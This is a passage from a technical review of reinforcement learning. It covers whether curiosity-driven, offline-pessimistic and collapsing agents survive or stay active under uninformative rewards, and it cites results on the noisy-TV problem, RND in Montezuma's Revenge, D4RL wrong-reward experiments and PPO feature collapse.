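A curiosity reward computed as a squared error is never negative, so if training code assigns a value of zero to everything after death, the reward also encourages survival, just as a constant +1 does. Burda and colleagues note that a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in some games, such as Breakout. An experimenter who leaves the end-of-episode signal in place can't tell how much of an agent's survival comes from curiosity.

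They therefore removed the signal. The return now continues past death into the next life, so dying is just another transition that leads to the start of the game. They add that previous studies without game rewards had neglected this point. Pathak and colleagues' Mario agents may have dodged enemies partly because of the accidental survival bonus.

The agents still avoided dying. According to Burda and colleagues, this is because death returned them to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. Suppose an agent at the edge of the territory it knows receives a reward of 1 per step, and death would send it back to a start 50 familiar, unrewarded steps away. With γ = 0.99, staying alive is worth 100. Dying is worth 0.99⁵⁰ × 100, or about 61, because the agent has to walk back before it receives any more reward. If the return stopped at death, dying would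 be worth zero. Removing the end-of-episode signal therefore reduces the loss from dying from 100 to about 39.

The preference reverses if the agent is trapped in a room it has fully explored. Staying alive there is worth nothing, while dying is still worth 61, so the agent should look for the quickest way to die. It would also seek death in a game that restarted somewhere new each time. Suppose the left door at the junction restarted the game at a junction with new decorations each time, while the room on the right and its three chambers always looked the same. A curious agent would soon take the left door again and again. When that door ends the episode for good, avoiding it is best under most of the drawn reward functions.

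The survival of curious agents is a poor example of the power-seeking regularity, because they all have one kind of goal and avoid death only where the restart is dull. Avoiding death also saves them only time, not options, since after a restart they can return to every place they could reach before.

Burda and colleagues' explanation is plausible but not directly tested, because they didn't vary the restart point. An experiment could test it by changing only where the game resumes after a death. The best available evidence that curiosity can favour destruction comes from *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), which trained two kinds of curious agent in environments where things go wrong on their own. A simulated humanoid slid towards a cliff or stood on a pedestal while objects hit it. The curious agents learned to jump off both, which maximised the variety and number of their falls.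 The fall itself was novel, regardless of what came after it. In Tetris, curious agents made a growing number of distinct block patterns instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse over time.

Berseth and colleagues mainly studied the opposite reward. Their agent receives log p(s), where p(s) is the probability of the current state under a simple model of the states seen so far in the episode. Familiar states give a higher reward, so the agent tries to keep its surroundings predictable. It learned to play Tetris almost perfectly and to brace itself at the edge of the cliff.

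That reward doesn't make agents active everywhere either. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of agent in an unchanging maze and in a field of randomly moving butterflies, where catching a butterfly makes the scene more predictable. The table combines their findings with those of Berseth and colleagues.

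| Environment | Agent that seeks surprise | Agent that minimises surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Builds more varied piles and scores worse | Survives with almost perfect play |
| Humanoid beside a cliff | Jumps off | Braces itself at the edge |
| Unchanging maze | Explores and finds the goal | Stands still |
| Large field of butterflies | Avoids the butterflies | Catches the butterflies |

Seeking surprise and minimising it each keep the agent alive or active in some environments but not in others. Hugessen and colleagues also built an agent that chooses between these two rewards before each episode. It favours the one that makes the unpredictability of its experience differ most from a random agent's. It learned to seek surprise in the maze and to minimise it in Tetris, without ever seeing the score of either game.

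### The noisy television

An agent that is rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck watching a television that shows static. Its forward model can never learn to predict the next image, so the reward never fades. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

Suppose an agent's reward is its squared prediction error, and it can watch a coin being tossed. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best possible prediction is 1/2, so the reward is 1/4 on every toss. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, watching the coin forever is worth 25. Now suppose a new room gives a reward of 1 on the first step and 10% less on each step after that, for a discounted total of about 9. If the room is right beside the coin, the agent does best to explore it for about 14 steps and then return to the coin. If the room is ten familiar steps away, the trip there and back is worth about 24.4, including all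 the later tosses, so the agent should never leave the coin.

Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in one of their mazes, which had nine rooms and a reward for reaching the last one. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents with curiosity added typically learned to reach it every time. The team then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. With the television, the agents learned drastically more slowly, though some eventually reached the last room consistently.

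In *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024), some agents rewarded for prediction error did nothing but travel in circles, fixated on walls that changed at random. They were competently following an informative reward that led them to noise, though to an observer this would look like aimless wandering. The changing walls did not harm a version that measured curiosity in the network's hidden state instead of in what the agent observed.

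Better training wouldn't solve the problem, because the fault is in the reward itself. In the alarm machine described by Viteri and colleagues, the agent loses its display if it finds out whether the alarm will ever ring. They proved that every policy that maximises the discounted sum of surprise keeps the display, at any discount factor, even though its random digits and colours follow a known rule and the agent can learn nothing from them. A reward for information gain, which measures how much the agent's beliefs about the machine change, favours finding out about the alarm at every discount factor.

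### Random network distillation in Montezuma's Revenge

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and two colleagues, 2018) proposed a different remedy, random network distillation (RND), which removes the need to predict the future. A target network with fixed random weights converts each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce that list from the same screen, and its squared error is the reward. The correct list depends only on the current screen, not on chance, and the error is high mainly for screens unlike those the second network has trained on.

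The RND team tested its agents on Montezuma's Revenge, the game used in the theory of retargetability to consider whether an agent ever leaves the first room. An agent that acts at random leaves that room only once every few million steps. With no reward from the game, RND agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and in one run they found 21. Agents whose return continued past "game over" explored more than those whose return stopped there. The team argues that an agent that can expect no return after death may become too cautious to attempt a difficult jump.

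When the team added the game's own score to the reward, RND reached an average of 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for ordinary PPO without curiosity and 4,753 for human players. An agent that used the older method of predicting the next screen reached only 400. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The test version of the game sometimes repeated the previous action, so near a doorway the agent couldn't tell whether one more step would carry it across. This was an unintended case of the noisy-television problem. RND gave no reward for these crossings because both rooms were familiar.

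The RND agent's behavior around danger is hard to explain by a drive for self-preservation. Once it had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often kept interacting with things that could kill it, which Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that the curiosity reward stays high in such moments because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The reward also rose when the agent lost a life.

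The agent was also bad at keeping its options open. The first level has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once. To finish the level, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors by leaving easier doors shut. The agent rarely did this. It usually used a key at the first opportunity, because opening a door earned points immediately and the curiosity reward for saving the key was too small to make up for the lost points.

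### What has replaced prediction error

RND doesn't fully solve the television problem. It gives little reward for a random choice between two familiar screens, but it keeps rewarding the agent for watching a television that always shows new images, because the second network hasn't learned them. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) adds a memory of past surprises and rewards only unusual kinds of surprise, so the agent soon stops getting rewarded for watching one random channel after another. This improved results in several games, including Montezuma's Revenge.

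*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) rewards learning progress instead. The idea dates from the early 1990s, but researchers had long thought it required too much computation to use at scale. The reward is the error the forward model would have made before its latest update minus the error it makes now, both on a logarithmic scale. A second network estimates the earlier error. A coin toss is as unpredictable after an update as before, so the agent gets no reward on average for watching one.

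One of their tests is especially relevant to distinguishing inaction from other behaviour. In a task where a car moves along a valley, they added an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observations with random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and measured the share that each agent visited over five runs.

| Curiosity reward | Without noise | With noise available |
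|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Disagreement among several forward models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The agent in the first row presumably spent much of its time with the car frozen. A count of null actions would class it as inactive, although it was rewarded for standing still. The learning-progress agent held up best under noise, but the trade-off was lower coverage than several older methods in the noise-free version.

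Hou and colleagues also report that their method reached a meaningful score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. The reward declined as the agent ran out of things to learn, then rose sharply when it entered a new region. In a simpler test with images of handwritten digits, the reward fell to zero for both predictable and random transitions after about 150 training steps. This is the right response to noise, but it leaves an agent that has learned everything it can with almost no reward to guide it.

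The newest method, from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026), uses a reward that doesn't run out. It trains a network to recognise which later states follow from a given state and action. The network places each state and action close to the states that usually follow, and the agent earns more reward when it later reaches a state far from the earlier state and action by this measure. Television static doesn't help the network match states with their futures, so the network learns to ignore it, and the agent performed equally well with and without a television.

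In simulated mazes with no outside reward, this agent covered more ground than RND, a random agent or Pathak and colleagues' method. A humanoid robot in a U-shaped maze learned to jump over the wall, which it did not learn to do with any of the other methods. The agent also did best in Craftax-Classic, a game where the player must find food, make tools and fight enemies. The team measured success there by the number of achievements unlocked, so the result is better evidence of varied activity than of long survival.

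No single method does best in every environment. A 2025 method that rewards an agent for getting far in time from the states it has already visited did about as well as Mohamed and colleagues' agent in one maze and better at moving objects with a robot arm. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that their agent does better in survival games because its reward favours states that can lead to a larger set of possible futures. If so, the agent seeks options because it is rewarded for having them, much like an agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle. Older curiosity methods rewarded only surprise, and agents trained with them kept their options open or gave them up depending on which was more surprising.

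## Agents trained on recorded data with wrong rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of what another agent or a person did, without trying any actions itself during training. Each entry lists a state, an action, the reward and the next state. This method suits fields such as healthcare, where trial and error could hurt someone. It also allows an unusually clean test of uninformative rewards, because a researcher can overwrite the rewards and leave the states and actions unchanged.

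Agents trained on recorded data with altered rewards sometimes survive longer than the agent that produced the data, and even do its task better. Part of the reason is a safeguard called pessimism, which most offline algorithms include.

### Why offline algorithms are pessimistic

An offline agent must estimate the value of actions that the record hardly covers. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the critic to someone who knows only the terrain where the data were collected and has to guess about the rest. Some guesses will be too high by chance, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick those. If the agent could try the action, it would get a worse result than it estimated and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment in which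 standard algorithms trained on a fixed record did worse than the mediocre agent that had produced it, and the gap was wider with larger records.

The usual remedy is to lower the value of poorly covered actions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rule for one such method, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), which in simplified notation is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − Γ(s, a)

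The reward r and the average value of the next state s′ are estimates from the record, and the penalty Γ grows with their uncertainty. Suppose the penalty is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the record. An action that appears 1,000 times with an average return of 0.6 gets a value of about 0.57. An action that appears once and happened to return 1 gets a value of 0, but the agent would choose it if there were no penalty.

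A pessimistic agent still has preferences when every reward is zero, because the penalties for going where the data is sparse remain. Its whole objective is then to spend its time where the recorded data is dense, much as an entropy bonus in the return becomes the whole objective when the reward disappears.

### Sixteen thousand agents

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents to test the effects of wrong rewards. They replaced the true rewards in the recorded data with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or their negatives. As in the cart-pole task, the random numbers work as a noise reward even though each stayed attached to its entry in the data.

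Fifteen of the records came from D4RL, a standard collection, and covered three simulated robots: the one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker2d, and halfcheetah, whose episodes never end early. Each robot had one record from each of an agent acting at random, a half-trained ("medium") agent and an expert, plus a medium-expert mixture and a "medium-replay" record of varied behaviour from several policies. The other fifteen covered Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door.

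Li and colleagues tested five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, IQL and CQL are popular with practitioners, and the decision transformer predicts actions from a target return and has no built-in pessimism. The table shows selected D4RL results, averaged over ten training runs. A score of 0 corresponds roughly to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The number in brackets is the average episode length in steps, with a maximum of 1,000. "Imitation" is a network trained only to predict the recorded action.

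| Record and algorithm | Record itself | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Noise | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium, ATAC | 44.3 (457) | 53.3 (541) | 84.8 (808) | 94.0 (1,000) | 92.3 (999) | 91.5 (998) |
| Hopper random, ATAC | 1.2 (22) | 3.6 (93) | 5.6 (79) | 22.6 (714) | 18.4 (553) | 30.5 (959) |
| Walker2d medium, ATAC | 62.0 (840) | 68.1 (895) | 86.8 (977) | 76.6 (1,000) | 76.8 (998) | 72.7 (1,000) |
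| Hopper medium-replay, PSPI | 15.0 (197) | 26.7 (345) | 101.4 (1,000) | 32.4 (1,000) | 46.9 (996) | 31.0 (1,000) |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 62.0 (840) | 68.1 (895) | 81.4 (991) | 2.0 (105) | 1.2 (87) | 14.5 (322) |
| Halfcheetah medium-expert, ATAC | 64.4 (1,000) | 67.9 (1,000) | 91.5 (1,000) | 46.4 (1,000) | 44.9 (1,000) | 41.0 (1,000) |

On the medium hopper dataset, ATAC scored higher when trained with a reward of zero than with the true reward. Its hopper stayed up for nearly the whole episode, about twice as long as the hopper in the dataset. Imitation did much worse, so the agent wasn't just copying the data.

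The negative reward reversed the sign of the hopper's usual reward, so falling over at once would have earned more reward than hopping forwards, yet the agent hopped forwards for 998 steps. A noise reward with a positive average favours long episodes by itself, but that can't explain the results for the zero and negative rewards.

Some of the surviving robots probably hardly moved. The agents trained on the random record with zero rewards scored 22.6 in 714 steps, about what a hopper would get for balancing on the spot. PSPI's score of 31.0 on the medium-replay record is also about what a hopper would get for balancing.

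Agents trained with wrong rewards also did well on many of the robot-arm tasks. ATAC with zero rewards inserted a peg in 88% of episodes, compared with 82% with the true reward and 58% for imitation. But it opened a drawer in only 35% of episodes, compared with 72% with the true reward and 88% for imitation.

### Lava, a key and a hidden constraint

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small gridworld, where the true reward is +1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. The recorded runs were far from perfect, and those that touched lava ended early, while the others continued until time ran out. An agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. PEVI reached the key with all three wrong rewards, whereas imitation failed.

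For example, suppose an episode has 20 steps, the penalty is 1/√n, and each step with no recorded data counts as −1.

1. An agent that walks into lava at step 5 leaves 15 steps unaccounted for. If the record covers the first five steps 100 times each, they cost 0.1 apiece, and the total is −15.5.
2. Wandering until time runs out through squares that the record covers only four times each costs 0.5 per step, or −10 in total.
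3. Walking to the key and staying there costs only 2 if the record covers each of those steps 100 times.

With a reward of zero, the agent goes to the key. Reversing the true reward makes the total −14.5 for lava and −3 for the key, so the agent still goes to the key.

In general, Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even though nobody wrote the constraint into it:

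maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

Here V_r(π) is the expected return of policy π under the recorded rewards, whether or not they are correct. V_c(π) is the expected discounted total of a cost that is 1 when the agent takes an action that the record never shows in that state, and 0 otherwise. Because the cost is never negative, the constraint rules out every such action. The reward only ranks the policies that satisfy the constraint, and if the reward is zero everywhere, they all tie.

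A pessimistic algorithm has to do reasonably well under every reward function that matches the recorded data, however bad the rewards are elsewhere. The proof uses one such function, which gives a large penalty for each step outside the data. To do reasonably well under that function, the policy must rarely take such steps.

An agent that only imitates recorded actions does not look ahead. If a recorded run stopped just before a fall, copying its actions leads the agent to the point where the data ends. Many steps before that point, a pessimistic agent already takes into account the penalty for leaving the data. Li and colleagues call this long-term tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

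Staying within the record leads to good performance only if the policies that do so happen to be good. Li and colleagues call this a positive data bias, and measure it by how far a policy that stays within the record can fall short of the best possible one. They found two main sources of this bias. In the medium hopper record, a run's score is almost proportional to its length, so whatever keeps the hopper up also scores well. In the expert records, a policy that stays within the record can do little except behave like an expert.

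### Where wrong rewards fail

Every recorded halfcheetah run lasts 1,000 steps, so run length doesn't indicate which behaviour is better. On the medium record, ATAC scored between 41 and 43 with the wrong rewards, about the same as imitation, and 51 with the true reward. On the medium-expert record, the wrong rewards roughly halved its score. That record contains many ways to keep going, some nearly useless and some excellent, and pessimism doesn't help the agent choose the better ones.

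The varied medium-replay data show the same problem in robots that can fall. PSPI kept the hopper upright for practically the whole episode whichever reward it was given, but it scored 101.4 with the true reward and only 32.4 with a zero reward. Survival did not guarantee a high score because the data contained several ways to survive. This contradicts the common advice to collect data that are as varied as possible, at least when the reward is unreliable.

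CQL failed with wrong rewards on every walker2d record except the expert one, where it scored about 108 with each wrong reward. The researchers had also made another change to the walker2d and hopper records that matters a great deal, so these failures don't by themselves show that CQL depends on the reward much more than ATAC does.

### What happens when the falls are missing

Before training with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the final step of every run that ended in a fall, partly because D4RL doesn't store a valid next state for these steps. They also had a theoretical reason. If the data includes falls, an agent can stay within it by falling over, because the robot then remains in a recorded state forever.

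Li and colleagues checked the effect of shortening the records by training agents on them with the true reward. CQL's score on the medium walker2d record dropped from 81.4 to 2.1, about as low as with zero rewards or noise. Its low scores on that record are therefore poor evidence about the effect of wrong rewards. They suspect that CQL's value estimates became unstable without the final steps.

The results for ATAC and PSPI were judged to be similar with and without the deleted steps. This holds for most records, but not for the random hopper record. On that record, with the true reward, ATAC's episodes lasted 79 steps when the falls were included and 567 when they weren't. Most of the increase to 714 steps under zero rewards may therefore come from deleting the falls. The agent avoided falling because the record no longer contained any falls.

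The check didn't test wrong rewards with the original endings. With those endings, an agent given the negative reward could have escaped all further penalties in a familiar way, by falling over, and would probably have done so quickly. Even with a zero reward, the small penalties for uncertainty might make an ending attractive if the recorded data covered it well.

In the Meta-World tasks, Li and colleagues did the opposite and added endings. Runs normally last 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds, which generally creates no bias. They ended each run when the arm reached its goal and marked the goal as a final state. Success then became a familiar state that lasts forever, while a failed run broke off after 500 steps. The agents' preferences therefore depended on which endings the researchers had made familiar.

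The researchers also helped the agents by choosing how pessimistic each algorithm should be. For every algorithm except the decision transformer, they tried up to four settings on each dataset and reward, in two or three trial runs, and kept the one with the best performance under the true reward. The final agents never received the true reward in training, but choosing their settings this way required access to it.

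### Other tests, and what later studies do about it

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had independently noticed that many D4RL tasks hardly need a reward. On the medium hopper dataset, agents trained with an algorithm called AWR had an unnormalised score of 1,152 with the true reward, 964 with every reward set to zero, and 1,193 with every reward set to the dataset's average. But in a medium-sized maze, where the recorded agent had travelled between random places, the score fell from 134.6 with the true reward to about 30 with either constant.

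Imitation accounts for much of the effect in AWR and IQL, and it is a simpler explanation than a survival instinct. AWR copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected. If all rewards are zero, every action gets the same weight, and the algorithm becomes plain imitation. IQL weights actions in a similar way, and in Li and colleagues' experiment its zero-reward hopper scored 53.1 on the medium record, practically the same as imitation's 53.3. Imitation can't account for ATAC's hopper, which stayed up almost twice as long as the imitator.

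*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows the clearest limit to this effect. It tested the same three wrong rewards with IQL on new, more varied records. On eight Meta-World tasks, success rates ranged from 56% to 100% with the true reward, but from 0.2% to 26% when every reward was zero. On the box-closing task, the rate fell from 93.4% to 0.5%. Li and colleagues had found almost no difference on that task with the same algorithm (58% against 54%), but their record came from a scripted expert, with and without added noise. The effect evidently depends strongly on how the data is collected.

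Later studies mostly treat the survival instinct as a nuisance in testing. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the new Meta-World records because agents can't learn the tasks from them with random or constant rewards. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) avoids D4RL in its main tests and uses records collected with RND, the curiosity method. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a zero-reward agent for comparison on every task to show how much the reward contributes.

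Varied data can also help when the reward is good. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained agents to schedule jobs and found that they learned better from records of random solutions than from narrower records. The researchers suggest that a conservative learner undervalues good actions it has never seen, and that random solutions supply the missing examples. The advantage shrank or reversed when the reward no longer matched the objective or when the recorded runs were incomplete.

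### An instinct for the familiar

The name "survival instinct" fits only where leaving the situations covered by the recorded data means dying. Li, Misra and colleagues point out in *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, a summary of their study, that the recorded hopper runs stop just as the robot is about to fall. An agent that stays within the recorded situations therefore also avoids falling.

At the junction with two doors, the same tendency could have the opposite effect. Suppose every recorded run takes the left door, and the record includes the ended episode as a state that leads only to itself. A pessimistic agent with a reward of zero will then take the left door too. The room on the right has three exits, but none appears in the record, so the agent treats them as risky.

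Pessimism is almost the reverse of curiosity. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes optimism as an incentive to leave the current data and pessimism as an incentive to stay within them. Curious agents avoided death when it led back to somewhere familiar, but a pessimistic agent would be drawn to familiar places. A pessimistic agent also needs only one familiar way to continue at each step, whereas POWER increases with the number of useful alternatives. These agents survived far longer than a random policy would, but that doesn't show they valued having options.

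This tendency can be useful for safety. If a record contains only safe states, and some policy can stay within them, a pessimistic agent should rarely do anything unsafe. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting every unsafe step from 16 records and training agents with the true reward. The results were comparable to those of specialised safety algorithms, but ATAC evidently had trouble learning to stay close to the safe data in the four tasks that involved moving in circles, where its safety costs were between 2.8 and 6 times the limit.

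A pessimistic agent will preserve bad behaviour as readily as good behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that if the data are biased against what the user wants, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour. They give racial and gender bias as examples, and note that relabelling the data with a different reward can't easily remove such bias. If every recorded decision treats one group unfairly, fair treatment of that group does not appear in the data, so the algorithm penalises it.

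## Policies and networks that collapse

Further training can make an agent worse. A simulated robot that has learned to walk may begin to fall over after a few million more training steps, and a program that played a game well may stop responding to the screen. The reward in such cases is often informative, as it was for the stuck Pokémon agents, but the agent can look much like one whose reward carries no information. One therefore has to rule out a damaged network before concluding that the reward is uninformative.

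### Three failures and how to measure them

Researchers use the word "collapse" for three failures that can occur separately.

A policy can become nearly deterministic before the agent has found good behaviour. When the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, policy entropy measures how random its choices are. When an action is a number, such as the force on a joint, the policy usually draws it from a bell curve, and the curve's standard deviation, σ, measures the randomness. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the same failure in language models and calls it entropy collapse.

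A network's features can also lose variety. The features are the outputs of the last hidden layer, from which the final layer computes action probabilities or values. If two states have the same features, the agent can't treat them differently. Feature rank counts the independent directions that the features span over a large sample of states. A related measure is the share of inactive units. The most common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens in every state, the unit contributes nothing and receives no gradient that could reactivate it.

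The third failure is loss of plasticity, in which a network can no longer learn a new target. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured it by saving copies of an agent's network during training, then training each copy for a fixed number of steps to reproduce the outputs of a new, randomly initialised network. If later copies end with larger errors, the network has lost plasticity.

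Entropy can't stand in for the other two measures, as three simple policies show.

| Policy | Average entropy | Responds to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left in every state | 0 bits | No |
| Goes left in half of the states and right in the other half | 0 bits | Yes |
| Picks left, right or wait with equal probability in every state | 1.58 bits | No |

### How PPO's safeguard fails

PPO limits how fast the policy can change. After the agent collects a batch of experience, the program makes several passes over it. For each recorded action, it compares the action's current probability with its probability when the agent took it. Once a good action has become, say, 1.2 times as likely, that sample no longer raises the action's probability. One would expect this limit to prevent sudden collapses.

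Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, studied why it doesn't. They trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated bodies (an ant, a half-cheetah, a humanoid and a hopper), with five runs per setting. They describe a chain of events:

1. As the policy changes, the agent meets different states and earns different returns. Repeated passes over each batch fit the network closely to data that soon go out of date.
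2. The inputs to the last hidden layer grow. This happened in every game and with every body.
3. Units become inactive and the feature rank falls. It fell in five of the six games, and in seven of eight tests that combined the four bodies with two types of unit.
4. The features of different states become nearly proportional to each other, so an update for one state also changes the policy in others.
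5. PPO's limit checks each action only in the state where the agent took it, so it can't stop these side effects. The larger changes damage the features further.
6. The network loses the ability to tell states apart and to fit new targets, so further training doesn't repair it.

To illustrate step 5, suppose only one feature is left, and it is twice as large in state B as in state A. In both states, an action with a probability of 0.5 turns out to be good, and the limit on its probability is 0.6. The probability reaches the limit in B first, when it is only about 0.55 in A. Updates from the sample in A then continue until the probability there reaches 0.6, which also raises the probability in B to about 0.69. That is a 38% increase in B, almost twice what the limit should allow. If the two states had separate features, both probabilities would stop at about 0.6.

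Performance collapsed in three of the six games and with three of the four bodies. It collapsed sooner when the program made more passes over each batch. In the game Phoenix, violations of the limit had no clear relationship with feature quality while the features were still varied, but they became much larger once the features' rank was very low. Moalla and colleagues therefore claim a causal link mainly around the time of the collapse. It is less clear what starts the deterioration.

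*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) supports part of this account. In several simulated robot tasks, PPO's score fell gradually over long training while successive policies differed more and more. Capping the size of the weights kept these differences small, and the scores continued to improve. The cap could have helped in other ways, so this doesn't show that the larger policy changes caused the decline.

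The collapsed game policies had high entropy. They gave nearly the same, almost uniform action probabilities in every state, because only the constant terms in the final layer still had any effect. An agent that samples from these probabilities wanders. The same network would repeat one action forever if the program always took the most probable action, so a single setting in the code can determine whether an observer sees wandering or inaction.

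### Learning one task after another

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether experienced PPO agents can still learn. In their main environment, an agent has 100 steps to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in a small maze. Training began with 100 mazes. Between rounds, the researchers either shuffled the pixels of the agent's view, replaced the mazes with 100 new ones, or added 100 new mazes. They compared an agent that kept its weights with one that started each round from new random weights.

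Over ten rounds, the experienced agent got worse when the researchers shuffled the pixels or replaced the mazes. The decline with replaced mazes is surprising because the task hadn't changed and the new mazes came from the same distribution as the old ones. When the researchers added mazes instead, earlier experience helped the agent somewhat on the mazes it trained on, but the agent did worse on unseen mazes than the one that started from scratch.

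Agents with larger weights and more inactive units tended to perform worse. Neither the size of the gradients nor the size of the weight changes had a significant linear relationship with performance. When Juliani and Ash put all their measures into one statistical model, the number of inactive units no longer predicted performance on the training mazes, so weight growth may account for the link between inactive units and worse performance. They note that such correlations don't establish a cause.

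### When a policy's actions become too precise

An agent can lose its abilities even if its task never changes. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ant with PPO to move forwards on a floor with constant friction. Its average performance over 30 runs rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. Most units in its network had become inactive, and the network's weights had grown steadily.

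Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, trace such failures to the policy's standard deviation. Suppose a policy draws an action a from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to the mean is

(a − μ)/σ²

The distance a − μ is typically about σ, so the gradient is typically about 1/σ, and halving σ doubles it. Grieco and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that the curvature of PPO's objective grows roughly as 1/σ², so halving σ roughly quadruples the curvature. A step size that was safe before can then overshoot. The curvature also becomes concentrated in a limited number of directions, a pattern that earlier research had linked to loss of plasticity.

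They checked these predictions by training a simulated robot arm 30 times and resetting σ to its initial value every 500 iterations. The measured exponents were slightly above 1 for the gradient and about 2 for the curvature, as predicted.

They then returned to the ant, this time with friction that changed every 2 million steps, and ran each method 100 times. Under standard PPO, σ and the reward collapsed together. Penalties on large weights prevented both. Two further experiments changed σ or the step size directly:

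- The team copied the course of σ from a successful run with a weight penalty and imposed it on standard PPO. The rewards were then comparable, without the penalty.
- They let σ shrink as it normally does under PPO but reduced the step size in proportion to σ². The ant no longer collapsed, but its rewards stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods.

Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ can fully explain why several well-known remedies work. Their explanation is convincing for the ant, but it can't be general, because Moalla and colleagues' Atari agents chose among separate buttons and so had no σ, and their entropy was high after the collapse.

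It also seems unlikely that an empty reward would make σ shrink in the same way. If the program adjusts the logarithm of σ, a simple policy-gradient update changes it in proportion to

A × [(a − μ)²/σ² − 1]

where A is the advantage. Under a noise reward, the bracket averages zero, so σ drifts with no preferred direction, like the logit in the earlier two-action example. Under an informative reward, once the mean is good, actions near it score better than distant ones, and σ shrinks systematically. A policy of this kind usually becomes too precise because it has learned something.

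### Games where the reward stays at zero

In a game with very rare rewards, an agent may receive only zeros for millions of steps, so its network trains on a target that hardly varies. This is the closest that most research on collapse comes to studying a reward that carries no information.

Lyle and colleagues compared Montezuma's Revenge, where agents rarely score, with Pong, where every point gives a reward. They trained three variants of DQN three times each. Feature rank was lower in Montezuma's Revenge, and several agents' features collapsed there. The collapse was worst in the variant whose network makes many predictions of the return at once, all of which were trained toward zero.

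A simplified calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose there is one state, with feature φ and final-layer weight w, so its estimated value is wφ. The reward is zero, so the training target is γwφ, which is lower than the estimate by (1 − γ)wφ. If training adjusts φ to reduce this error, then

dφ/dt = −(1 − γ)w²φ

and φ shrinks exponentially towards zero. Lyle and colleagues prove a version of this for many states. If the policy earns no reward, the features of every state converge to zero, and so does the feature rank. Their proof assumes infinitely many outputs with fixed random weights and a continuous training process, so it is only a guide to what real networks do.

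One version of their result also covers a constant nonzero reward c. If episodes never end, every state has the value c/(1 − γ). The features of all states then converge to the same list of numbers, so together they have rank 1. Either way, the network loses the information it needs to tell states apart.

A network that outputs zero everywhere is perfectly accurate if the reward has always been zero so far. The collapse becomes a problem when a reward finally arrives, because the network may be unable to connect it with the state that led to it. Lyle and colleagues saw this in a version of Pong that didn't penalise lost points. One agent's features collapsed early, and it learned the game only after they recovered.

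The calculation also suggests that a DQN agent with fully collapsed features would rank the same action best in every state, because its estimated values would depend only on the constant terms in the final layer. It would repeat that action except when its exploration rule forced a random one. Lyle and colleagues report scores and measurements of the network, which don't show whether their agents behaved this way.

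An uninformative reward can do more damage to a PPO agent's policy when the policy shares layers with the critic. In Gravitar, another game with rare rewards, Moalla and colleagues found that the critic's features collapsed before the policy's. When the two shared all their layers except the last, the critic's collapse ruined the policy as well.

They then tested the effect of rare rewards more directly in Phoenix, where rewards are normally frequent, by hiding each reward with 90% probability. Sharing layers helped with the full rewards but hurt once most of them were hidden. Because the game was the same in both cases, this is the best evidence here that a shortage of reward can itself damage a policy. However, the remaining 10% of rewards were informative.

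### Actions that keep changing for no benefit

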